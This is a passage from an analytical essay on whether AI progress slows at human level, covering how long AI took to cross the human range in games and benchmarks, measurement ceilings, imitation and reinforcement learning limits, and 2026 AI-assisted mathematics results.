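| Signal speed | 300,000 kilometres a second | about 0.1 kilometres a second in the fastest nerve fibres | about 3 million-fold |

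The energy gap is the most informative, because nobody knows how to build anything close to Bremermann's limit or the Bekenstein bound. Its size is uncertain, and it shrinks to a factor of about 7,000 if each of the brain's operations erases a hundred bits. But a machine need not be limited to 20 watts, and a computer that avoids erasing information can in principle use less energy than Landauer's figure.

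None of these limits is near human level, but a large gap in computing need not mean a large gap in ability. On the chess trend, 700,000 times as much computing would add about 1,400 Elo points, which means odds of more than 3,000 to one for the stronger player. For the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary travel costs, even 10^34 times as much computing would let the best guaranteed method handle only about 113 more cities in the same time.

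## How AI has moved through the range of human ability

Physics and the theory of computation allow for intelligence well above the human level, but that doesn't guarantee engineers can build it. The history of AI provides a more direct test. On many tasks, machines started out no better than a beginner and now outperform the best person in the world. If human level were a plateau, their progress should have slowed sharply as they passed the typical adult.

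### A narrow human range or a wide one

How long a machine takes to get from beginner to champion level depends partly on how much people differ. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, argues that they differ very little. He draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, and the last two almost touching. His line is longer than the everyday scale, on which intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so their brains differ far less in design from each other than from a chimpanzee's. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

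If Yudkowsky is right, AI could cross the human range almost before anyone noticed. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander gives the example of an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, and then might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level a day later.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, which presents Grace's case, collects evidence that the range is wide. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and a player with a 2,000-point lead has expected odds of 100,000 to one in their favor. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced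 at least ten times as much as the least productive.

Large differences also appear among very able people. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) cites a 50-year study of more than 5,000 people identified as exceptionally talented when young. Within the top 1 per cent in ability, 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter later earned a patent, compared with 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter. In a group selected at a rate of one in 10,000, 19 per cent earned one.

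These are differences in achievement, which also depends on effort, training and opportunity. Patents go to whoever is first, so a small lead in ability can bring a large lead in output. Yudkowsky and Grace may both be right, because Yudkowsky is comparing designs and Grace is comparing performance. Mutation load, for example, could make people with the same design perform very differently.

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data, and he tries several ways to reconcile the two. One is that people may apply only a fraction of their brain's power to a task like chess. He compares them to a child who is allowed to run only one game on an expensive computer and has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. The worst players would then play about as badly as possible, however powerful their brains. But this doesn't explain why self-driving cars seemed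 to him to have stalled somewhere between the worst drivers and the best, since driving uses abilities that brains evolved for.

Or the human range may be enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that took five years to reach 20 and kept gaining four points a year would need another 20 years to match the average person and 25 more to match Einstein. Progress toward Einstein's level would look slow even though the rate had stayed constant.

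A reader of the essay suggested, as a simpler explanation, that people hold contests against machines only where both sides have a chance. Nobody organises matches at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. A list of such contests will therefore contain too many tasks on which machines spent decades in the human range, which is a good reason not to treat the crossing times for games as typical.

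### How long the crossings took

AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross the range of human ability in several tasks, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* does the same for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years | How the level was judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the highest human rating | 49 | Elo ratings |
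| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, best player | Over 30 | Experts' estimates, then matches |
| Draughts | About 1956, beginner | 1994, close to the best player | About 38 | Games against people |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | About 20 | Games against people |
| Limit hold'em | 1997, above average | 2015, practically unbeatable | 18 | Reports of play, then a near-perfect strategy |
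| ImageNet (naming objects in photographs) | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 | Share of images for which five guesses all miss the label |

The starting dates are the weakest part of these estimates. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the 1957 rating from a book that seems to give no source for it. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses because early programs did not play in tournaments. The evidence in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* includes a television demonstration in 1956 and the reported effect of a demonstration on IBM's share price. Still, a crossing of four decades would remain long even if its starting date were wrong by five years.

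The first complete chess program appeared in 1957 and apparently already played like a beginner, so machines spent almost no time below the human range and then 49 years inside it. This difference need not mean that progress plateaued at human level, because a beginner is close to the bottom of the scale and there was little room for improvement below that level. The pattern is reversed in image recognition, where machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one.

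Chess programs improved about as fast after they overtook the best human players as before. The best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then to 3,558 by July 2020, or 47 points a year. Even allowing for the switch to ratings from games between computers, the ratings show no sign of a barrier near the level of the best human players.

In Go, AI improved even faster after passing the best human players. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. By October, a new version that had learned only by playing against itself was winning 89 of 100 games against the May version, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

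StarCraft, a war game played in real time, is harder to judge. Korzekwa (2020) recounts in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in 2018. Many observers complained that it won by giving commands faster and more accurately than any person could, and Korzekwa (2019) thinks they were mostly right, in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In 2019 a version with tighter limits on its speed ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players, but it did not clearly overtake the very best. DeepMind then largely stopped work on the game. Progress on a task can thus stop near the top of the human range simply because the developers have shown what they set out to show.

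Some games leave little room above good play. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful ten-year-old, who already never loses. Draughts leaves a little more room. Marion Tinsley, the champion who faced the program Chinook in 1994, lost only a handful of games in a career of some 45 years. In 2007 Chinook's developers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and worked out how to guarantee one from the starting position. No program can do better than that against a perfect opponent, though it could still get better at beating weaker ones. The best human play in draughts is close to a limit, but that limit comes from the rules of the game, and nobody has found a similar one in chess or Go.

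### Plateaus that come from the scale

ImageNet shows how the choice of scale can make progress appear to stop at human level. Each system gets five guesses at what a photograph contains. The untrained human level in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) comes from five people who tried the test and were right 74 to 89 per cent of the time, with a median of 81. The trained level comes from one person who had practised on several hundred images and was right 94.9 per cent of the time. Machines passed that level in 2015. Their accuracy then rose more slowly, as it had to, because a system that is right 96 per cent of the time can gain only four more percentage points.

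Sarah Constantin made this mistake in a blog post on trends in AI performance. She first wrote that progress in image recognition was flattening out as machines approached or passed human accuracy. She later added a correction, noting that the logarithm of the error rate had improved at a roughly constant pace from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012. On that scale, going from 20 per cent errors to 10 counts as much as going from 2 per cent to 1. The difference is clear in the results of the annual ImageNet contest:

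| Year | Error rate of the winner | Accuracy gained per year since the previous row | Fall in errors per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 6.5 points | 26% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.9 points | 38% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 points | 20% |

Progress after 2015 was about a tenth as fast as in the first two years when measured by accuracy, and about three-quarters as fast when measured by errors. Faults in the test's answer key may account for the slowdown that remains on the second measure. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that about 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong. In 2016 a team reviewed the mistakes of its own system, which had an error rate of 3.3 per cent, and found that only 43 per cent were real mistakes. In the rest, the label was wrong, referred to something inconspicuous or meant much the same as the system's guess.

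On those figures, a perfect system would still have had an error rate of about 1.9 per cent. If the same was true for the winners of 2015 and 2017, the errors that a perfect system would have avoided fell from about 1.7 per cent of images to 0.4, a faster improvement than any in the table. The calculation is rough, partly because a system can learn to reproduce faulty labels, but it shows that scores can level off while systems are still improving.

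A plateau of this kind tends to appear near human level because people write the answers used to score the systems. Constantin found that the best error rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell from about 0.7 per cent in 1998 to 0.4 within five years, but took until roughly 2018 to reach 0.21. The test has 10,000 digits, so the best system got 21 wrong. Some of the digits are so badly written that people disagree about them, so their labels are guesses that no system can reliably match.

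More recent tests have the same fault. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, has 2,500 questions from specialists in over a hundred subjects. The research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions that year and estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers. A model that knew the literature perfectly would be marked wrong on many of those questions.

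### How much room experts leave

Even a test without faulty answers can't measure ability beyond what its hardest questions require. Sotala judges how much better than an expert anyone could be by looking at how people become experts. They learn to recognise which features of a situation matter, which requires quick, clear feedback. He cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who lists weather forecasting, chess and accounting among the fields where experts perform well, and stockbroking, parole decisions and clinical psychology among those where they perform badly. In the second group, experienced people are sometimes hardly better than novices.

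Experts may predict poorly because the events are unpredictable or because people lack the tools to predict them. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorological theory made skilled forecasts possible. Sotala thinks the behaviour of individual people could become more predictable in the same way. He cites a 2015 study in which a computer judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. So in some fields the best experts may be far below what is possible, though nobody can tell how far until someone does better.

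Political forecasting indicates how much room there is to improve on typical forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a large contest in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a missile launch. Sotala reports their accuracy as Brier scores, on a version of the scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. At the end of the first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25, while the others scored 0.37. After the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07. Their forecasts for events 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts for events 100 days ahead.

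Superforecasters seem to predict better than other people because they weigh more possible causes. According to research that Sotala cites, people can usually keep only about three causes and six steps in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables. He infers that a machine with a larger working memory could forecast better than superforecasters. That is plausible, but a score of 0.07 is already close to perfect on the questions in that contest. The remaining room for improvement is mostly on longer-range questions, where chance also plays a larger part.

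Sotala expects returns to intelligence to diminish sharply at some point, but says nobody knows whether that point is near human level. He sees no obvious reason why it should be, since the size of the birth canal and the brain's energy use have nothing to do with how useful further intelligence is. He also says that returns may have been diminishing in the ordinary way all along.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

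In July 2025, when Epoch AI released the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent. Epoch later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in the top tier. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on that tier, or 42 out of 43, and had also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so the test doesn't measure performance on harder ones. But the scores did not stall at the level of a typical adult, who could solve none of the problems, or of a specialist, who could solve those in their own field.

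The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Each shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept those that at least two people solved. The average participant got about 60 per cent right, but AI systems scored below 10 per cent when the test launched in March 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54 per cent that December, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 per cent in February 2026. AI systems thus passed the average participant in less than a year, gaining 23 points in the last two months.

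ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with short games. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People can solve all the games, but every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent at the launch in March 2026.

The scoring exaggerated the gap. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score depends on the square of a system's efficiency relative to the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that solves a level in twice as many moves as that player gets a quarter of the marks, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that this baseline also reflected good luck, because in at least one level an early choice could make it impossible to finish in the lowest number of moves.

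By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's own methods to preserve the model's earlier reasoning between moves. R&D World reports that in the second set-up it used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* plots the number of moves as well as the score. The number of moves shows that the model is well past the typical player, while the score is too close to its maximum to show much further improvement. Neither measure includes the model's computation before each move, so the result doesn't show that the model learns with less effort than a person.

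Tests of persuasion have no maximum score set by people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If AI could only imitate good persuaders, it should only have matched them. However, this is one study, and it cannot show whether gains became harder after AI passed expert humans.

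In forecasting, AI is partway through the human range. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model in its ongoing contest had overtaken the median member of the public but was still behind superforecasters. The model's Brier score was 0.101 and the superforecasters' was 0.081, where lower is better and always guessing 50 per cent scores 0.25. The institute projected that the gap would close around November 2026, give or take a year or so. A system from the company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament in summer 2025.

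Two broader measures are better suited to detecting a change in the rate of progress, because neither stops at the score of a perfect human candidate. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so harder tests can still measure progress after models saturate easier ones. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 in December 2024, and reached 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The score therefore rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21. In the second period, AI overtook typical people on ARC-AGI-2 and specialists on FrontierMath. Epoch puts the rise at about 14 points a year since September 2024.

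METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out 29 months later, so it doubled about every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling every three to four months after GPT-5. METR revised some of its figures downwards by up to 20 per cent in March 2026. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so an apparent halt at 16 hours would be due to the test's limits.

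| Test | Do people set the ceiling? | Has AI passed people? | Pace around or after the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, top tier | Yes, they wrote the problems and answers | Yes, typical adults and probably any single specialist | No stall before the test ran out |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yes, only puzzles that people had solved | Yes, the average participant | No slowdown |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, the score depends on human efficiency | Only with OpenAI's own methods | Hidden by the maximum score |
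| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes, and some answers are wrong | No good measure of human performance | Scores rose from under 10 per cent to 37.5 during 2025 and went higher in 2026 |
| Persuasion | No | Yes, experts | Unknown |
| Forecasting | No, though chance limits the score | The public, but not superforecasters as of October 2025 | Still improving then |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | The index marks no human level | Faster since 2024, then steady |
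| METR's time horizon | No, but the tasks run out at about 16 hours | The scale marks no human level | Faster since 2024, unclear above 16 hours |

The last two rows are the best current evidence against a plateau, but they track progress over time without accounting for the effort behind it. Companies spent much more on AI during these years, which could have hidden a mild drop in returns. But effort did not grow nearly fast enough to hide a drop as large as the one in the earlier example, where *a* fell from 0.5 to 0.1.

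### Where people are still ahead

These tests have clear questions and quick marking, which suits machines. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving them the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure a trend, and other researchers might have been more lenient. Still, the cases suggest that a system can be far better than a typical adult at programming and lack a good researcher's judgement about what its results show.

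Strong systems can also have weaknesses that no competent person shares. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program much stronger than any professional. He used a tactic that another computer program had helped to find, surrounding his opponent's stones with a large loop, a danger that people notice easily. Alexander had suggested that similar unevenness might explain slow crossings, because a machine that is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others may have an average within the human range for years. He was still surprised that the average fell there so often. When a system is this uneven, the date it "reached human level" depends heavily on who its opponents are and what they try.

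Physical skill has progressed most slowly. AI Impacts quotes an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that 20 years of work had brought robotic grasping less than 1 per cent of the way to human level, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rates robots' dexterity below people's except on specific tasks. Both judgements are several years old, and robots have improved since. Progress was already slow far below human level, so this is not a plateau at human level. It fits better with the idea that some abilities are hard for machines at every level, perhaps because evolution has shaped movement for hundreds of millions of years and mathematical ability for very little time.

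In 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars had been stuck for a while below the level of a competent adult, but the apparent stall did not last. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published results from 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would have expected from human drivers in the same cities. The researchers work for the company, and the cars operate only in areas it has chosen. The comparison also includes people who were drunk or tired, so it does not show how the cars compare with the best drivers.

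## Whether learning from human work keeps AI near human level

Go programs overtook people by playing against themselves, but language models learn mostly from what people have written. A system trained to reproduce human work might stop improving at about the level of the people it learned from, a supposed limit called the imitation ceiling. Unlike the brain's need for energy or the laws of physics, this limit would both apply specifically to machines and explain why they should slow down near human level.

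### What a model gains by matching people

A language model is first trained to predict text. It reads part of a document and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and training adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty. Suppose that 70 per cent of writers complete a certain sentence with a mistake and 30 per cent with the truth. The model gets the smallest average penalty by giving the mistake a probability of 70 per cent. If it gave the truth 99 per cent, its average penalty would be about five times as large. More text doesn't stop training from favouring the mistake, because all of the text comes from people.

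Even a perfect imitator of human writing would exceed the level of a typical adult. Experts wrote much of the training text, and the opening of a document usually shows what kind of writer to imitate. The imitator's limit would therefore be within the range of expert ability, and a model that reached that limit in every subject would know more than any one person.

Predicting text can also take more ability than writing it, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023. Someone can write "8,633 is 89 times 97" after simply multiplying the two numbers, but a model that has seen only "8,633 is" has to do the harder work of finding the factors. Experimental results likewise depend on nature, so a better scientist than the author could predict them better than the author did. Training therefore continues to reward ability beyond the writers' own. But passages like these are a small part of all text, and nobody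 knows how much models learn from them.

### Averaging out mistakes

A model that imitates many people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only from players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500 on a scale similar to Elo. The models predicted the record of a game one character at a time, without seeing a board or being given the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

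The model that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and the one that learned from players rated up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. The first was the weaker, at roughly 1,450, but that is 450 points above the best players it learned from, so it should score about 93 per cent in games against them.

This worked only at temperatures close to zero. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours the options to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the best move and the rest divide evenly among six bad ones. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, as often as the players do. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results, it plays the best move 73 per cent of the time. Near zero, it almost always does. In effect, the model plays the move that the most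 players would choose, which filters out their individual blunders. Most of the benefit in the experiment came from a small number of positions where a blunder would have done serious damage.

A vote cannot remove a mistake that most players share. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not get past 1,500, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves it was trained on. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000. Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1,500, so the experiment shows a model surpassing the players it imitates only in the lower part of the human range. Zhang and colleagues say the result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

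They also prove that voting can help when the teachers are good at different things. This is closer to the situation of a language model, which learns from both chemists and lawyers. But the best answer still has to be reasonably common among the teachers. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that a vote among human players would never have chosen, since AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times.

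### Learning without human examples

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and it won all 100 of its games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search program looked ahead from these suggestions and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The developers then trained the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict who had won. A better network made the next search better, so the program could improve without a stronger teacher.

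David Silver and colleagues, who built AlphaGo Zero, also trained a similar network to imitate strong human players. The imitating network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them surprisingly late.

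Go is unusually well suited to self-play. A short program can apply the rules and decide who has won, a system playing itself always has an opponent of the right strength, and only computing power limits the number of games. Genewein and colleagues expect self-play to work in any field with a good enough simulator, but nobody has one for running a company or writing history. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that imitation is unnecessary in some fields, but it doesn't show how many.

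### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Language models can also learn from their own attempts when a computer can check the answers. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and have it write many solutions to a mathematics problem or a programming task. A checking program gives each solution a 1 if the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and a 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. In this form of reinforcement learning, the reward does not depend on how a person would have solved the problem.

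However, the model has to find a correct solution at least once before training can reinforce it. If it succeeds in one attempt in 100, a batch of 16 attempts has about a 15 per cent chance of containing a success. If it succeeds in one attempt in a million, that chance falls to 0.0016 per cent, and the model learns almost nothing from the problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that such training only brings out abilities that the base model already has. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

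| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Share solved in one attempt | Share solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The real results followed this pattern. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved about 9 per cent more problems than its reinforcement-trained version after 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school problems that the base model rarely got right, and found valid reasoning behind at least one correct answer in 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the results.

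Other researchers have reported gains beyond the base model. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that a small model, after longer training on more varied tasks, solved some problems that its base model had failed at every attempt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on simple steps lets a model build chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims similar gains from a curriculum, which is a planned sequence of training problems. Starting with easier problems should help because it gives the model some successes to learn from.

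The dispute was still open in October 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the gain from reinforcement learning to a few decisions that the base model would not make. It also describes earlier findings that base models can already check their work and backtrack after a mistake, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to do so. In one experiment it cites, starting the answer with a word such as "Alright" was enough to recover much of the gain.

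Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, so it completes the whole task in 0.6 per cent of attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95 per cent per step, the model completes the task 60 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues would say the ability was already there, since a few hundred attempts would have been enough. But with 50 steps, the base model would succeed about once in 120 billion attempts, and the trained model about once in 13. A person who improved that much would have learned to do something new, even if every step was familiar.

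The 2025 experiments are also a poor guide to the largest systems. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the reinforcement learning in mathematics used only school and competition problems. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often with artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the initial training on text, or more. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions. A developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model produce correct solutions more often, train a new base model on those solutions, and repeat the process. Each new base model could then exceed the limit of the previous one.

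### Whether machines can form new concepts

Models learn concepts as well as answers from people, and the concepts may be harder to get from another source. Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts because someone who experiences the physical world has to connect symbols to it. Today's models take concepts such as force and causality from human text. If they cannot form their own from raw data, they may become much faster than people and remember far more while still relying on human concepts.

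Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They are probably right, but no person could have done it either. Scientists needed more than two centuries, and many new instruments, to get from Newton to Einstein. A fairer test would be whether the model could make a single advance from what was known at the time.

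The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes a position paper by Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind. He accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it could have come up with them. Models learn by reducing the error in their predictions, and Newton's theory made very few errors. The main one was failing to predict a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Zahavy expects that an AI would have done the same.

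That would have been a sensible guess, since the same reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. Einstein also had a reason, independent of new data, to look for a new theory. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. A machine that looked for contradictions between accepted theories could have noticed this one. Resolving it is much harder than noticing it, so Zahavy may still be right about the creative step.

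*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) presents a formal argument that a language model's knowledge is strictly confined to its training data, including what the model has learned about typical continuations of that data. How restrictive this is depends on how far a continuation can depart from the training data. Most middle-game positions in the chess data of Zhang and colleagues occurred only once, yet their models could play from positions that were not in that data.

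Several groups are training models on old texts, partly to test such claims. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on texts published before 1931. One question they want to answer comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model with no knowledge of anything after 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt at this test, *Machina Mirabilis*.

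Keeping later knowledge out of training data is difficult. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, information about the Second World War and the United Nations got into talkie's training data despite a filter, since an old book may have a newer preface or footnotes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to ignore what it learned about later years does not reliably remove that knowledge.

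Talkie also learned from much less text than modern models do. It was trained on 260 billion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion, nearly 60 times as many, for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The old texts also contain scanning errors. According to The Decoder, a model trained on text from standard scanning software achieved only 30 per cent of the performance it would have reached with human transcriptions. If talkie fails to discover relativity, the most likely explanation will be that it is a weak model. A success would be more informative, provided that no later knowledge had leaked into the training data.

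Researchers can avoid old books by inventing worlds with unfamiliar laws. In June 2026 the British research agency ARIA (2026) described a benchmark in which AI agents experiment in simulated worlds to find the hidden rules. Leaks were a problem here too, because agents that could see records of earlier attempts sometimes read those instead of working out the rules. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* points out that if AI succeeded in artificial worlds but failed in the real one, this would suggest that physics itself had become the obstacle, because the remaining theories may be too complex or impossible to test.

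### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems test whether today's models can go beyond the human work they learned from, because nobody has written down the answers. In early 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that the main idea came from the model and that leading mathematicians verified it. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), a Google DeepMind system solved nine Erdős problems without human help, two of which had been open for 56 years.

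Larger claims followed, with different amounts of checking:

| Result announced in 2026 | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Erdős Problem 1196, on primitive sets | Leading mathematicians |
| Nine Erdős problems | Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof |
| The Riemann hypothesis, on prime numbers | Two organisations, with several proof-checking programs |
| The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the speed of quantum computers | Lean |
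| Faster algorithms for 3-SAT | An independent review, which was being organised in October |
| The forced Navier–Stokes problem, on whether a fluid's motion can break down | Announced by OpenAI; outside confirmation uncertain |

A program such as Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it proves the intended statement. The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many included Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

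The verified results are strong evidence against an imitation ceiling at the level of a typical adult, or even of most mathematicians. They are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because people had already defined the terms and posed the problems, which required no new concepts to state. Giorgos Evangelopoulos, quoted in NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, compares the systems to someone who finds a needle after others have built the haystack and said where to look. Proofs can also contain new concepts, but mathematicians may need years to decide whether any of these do.

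Few human researchers ever introduce a fundamental concept. Elon Musk similarly objected to Hassabis's test, arguing that matching Einstein would be a sign of superintelligence, not of ordinary human ability. If the abstraction barrier exists, it is near the top of the human range, and machines could surpass nearly everyone at most intellectual work before reaching it.

A proof cannot settle whether a theory in physics is true. IO+ reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra on an 83-page preprint about quantum gravity, which appeared in November. The preprint claims to get finite answers from calculations that usually give infinities. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt. Even if the calculations are correct, physicists lack the experiments to choose between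 the several consistent theories of quantum gravity that already exist, according to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026).

### The shortage of human text

Developers may run out of new text to train language models on before the models learn everything they could from human writing. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. A developer who used 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and multiplied that amount by 2.5 each year would reach 300 trillion in a little over three years.

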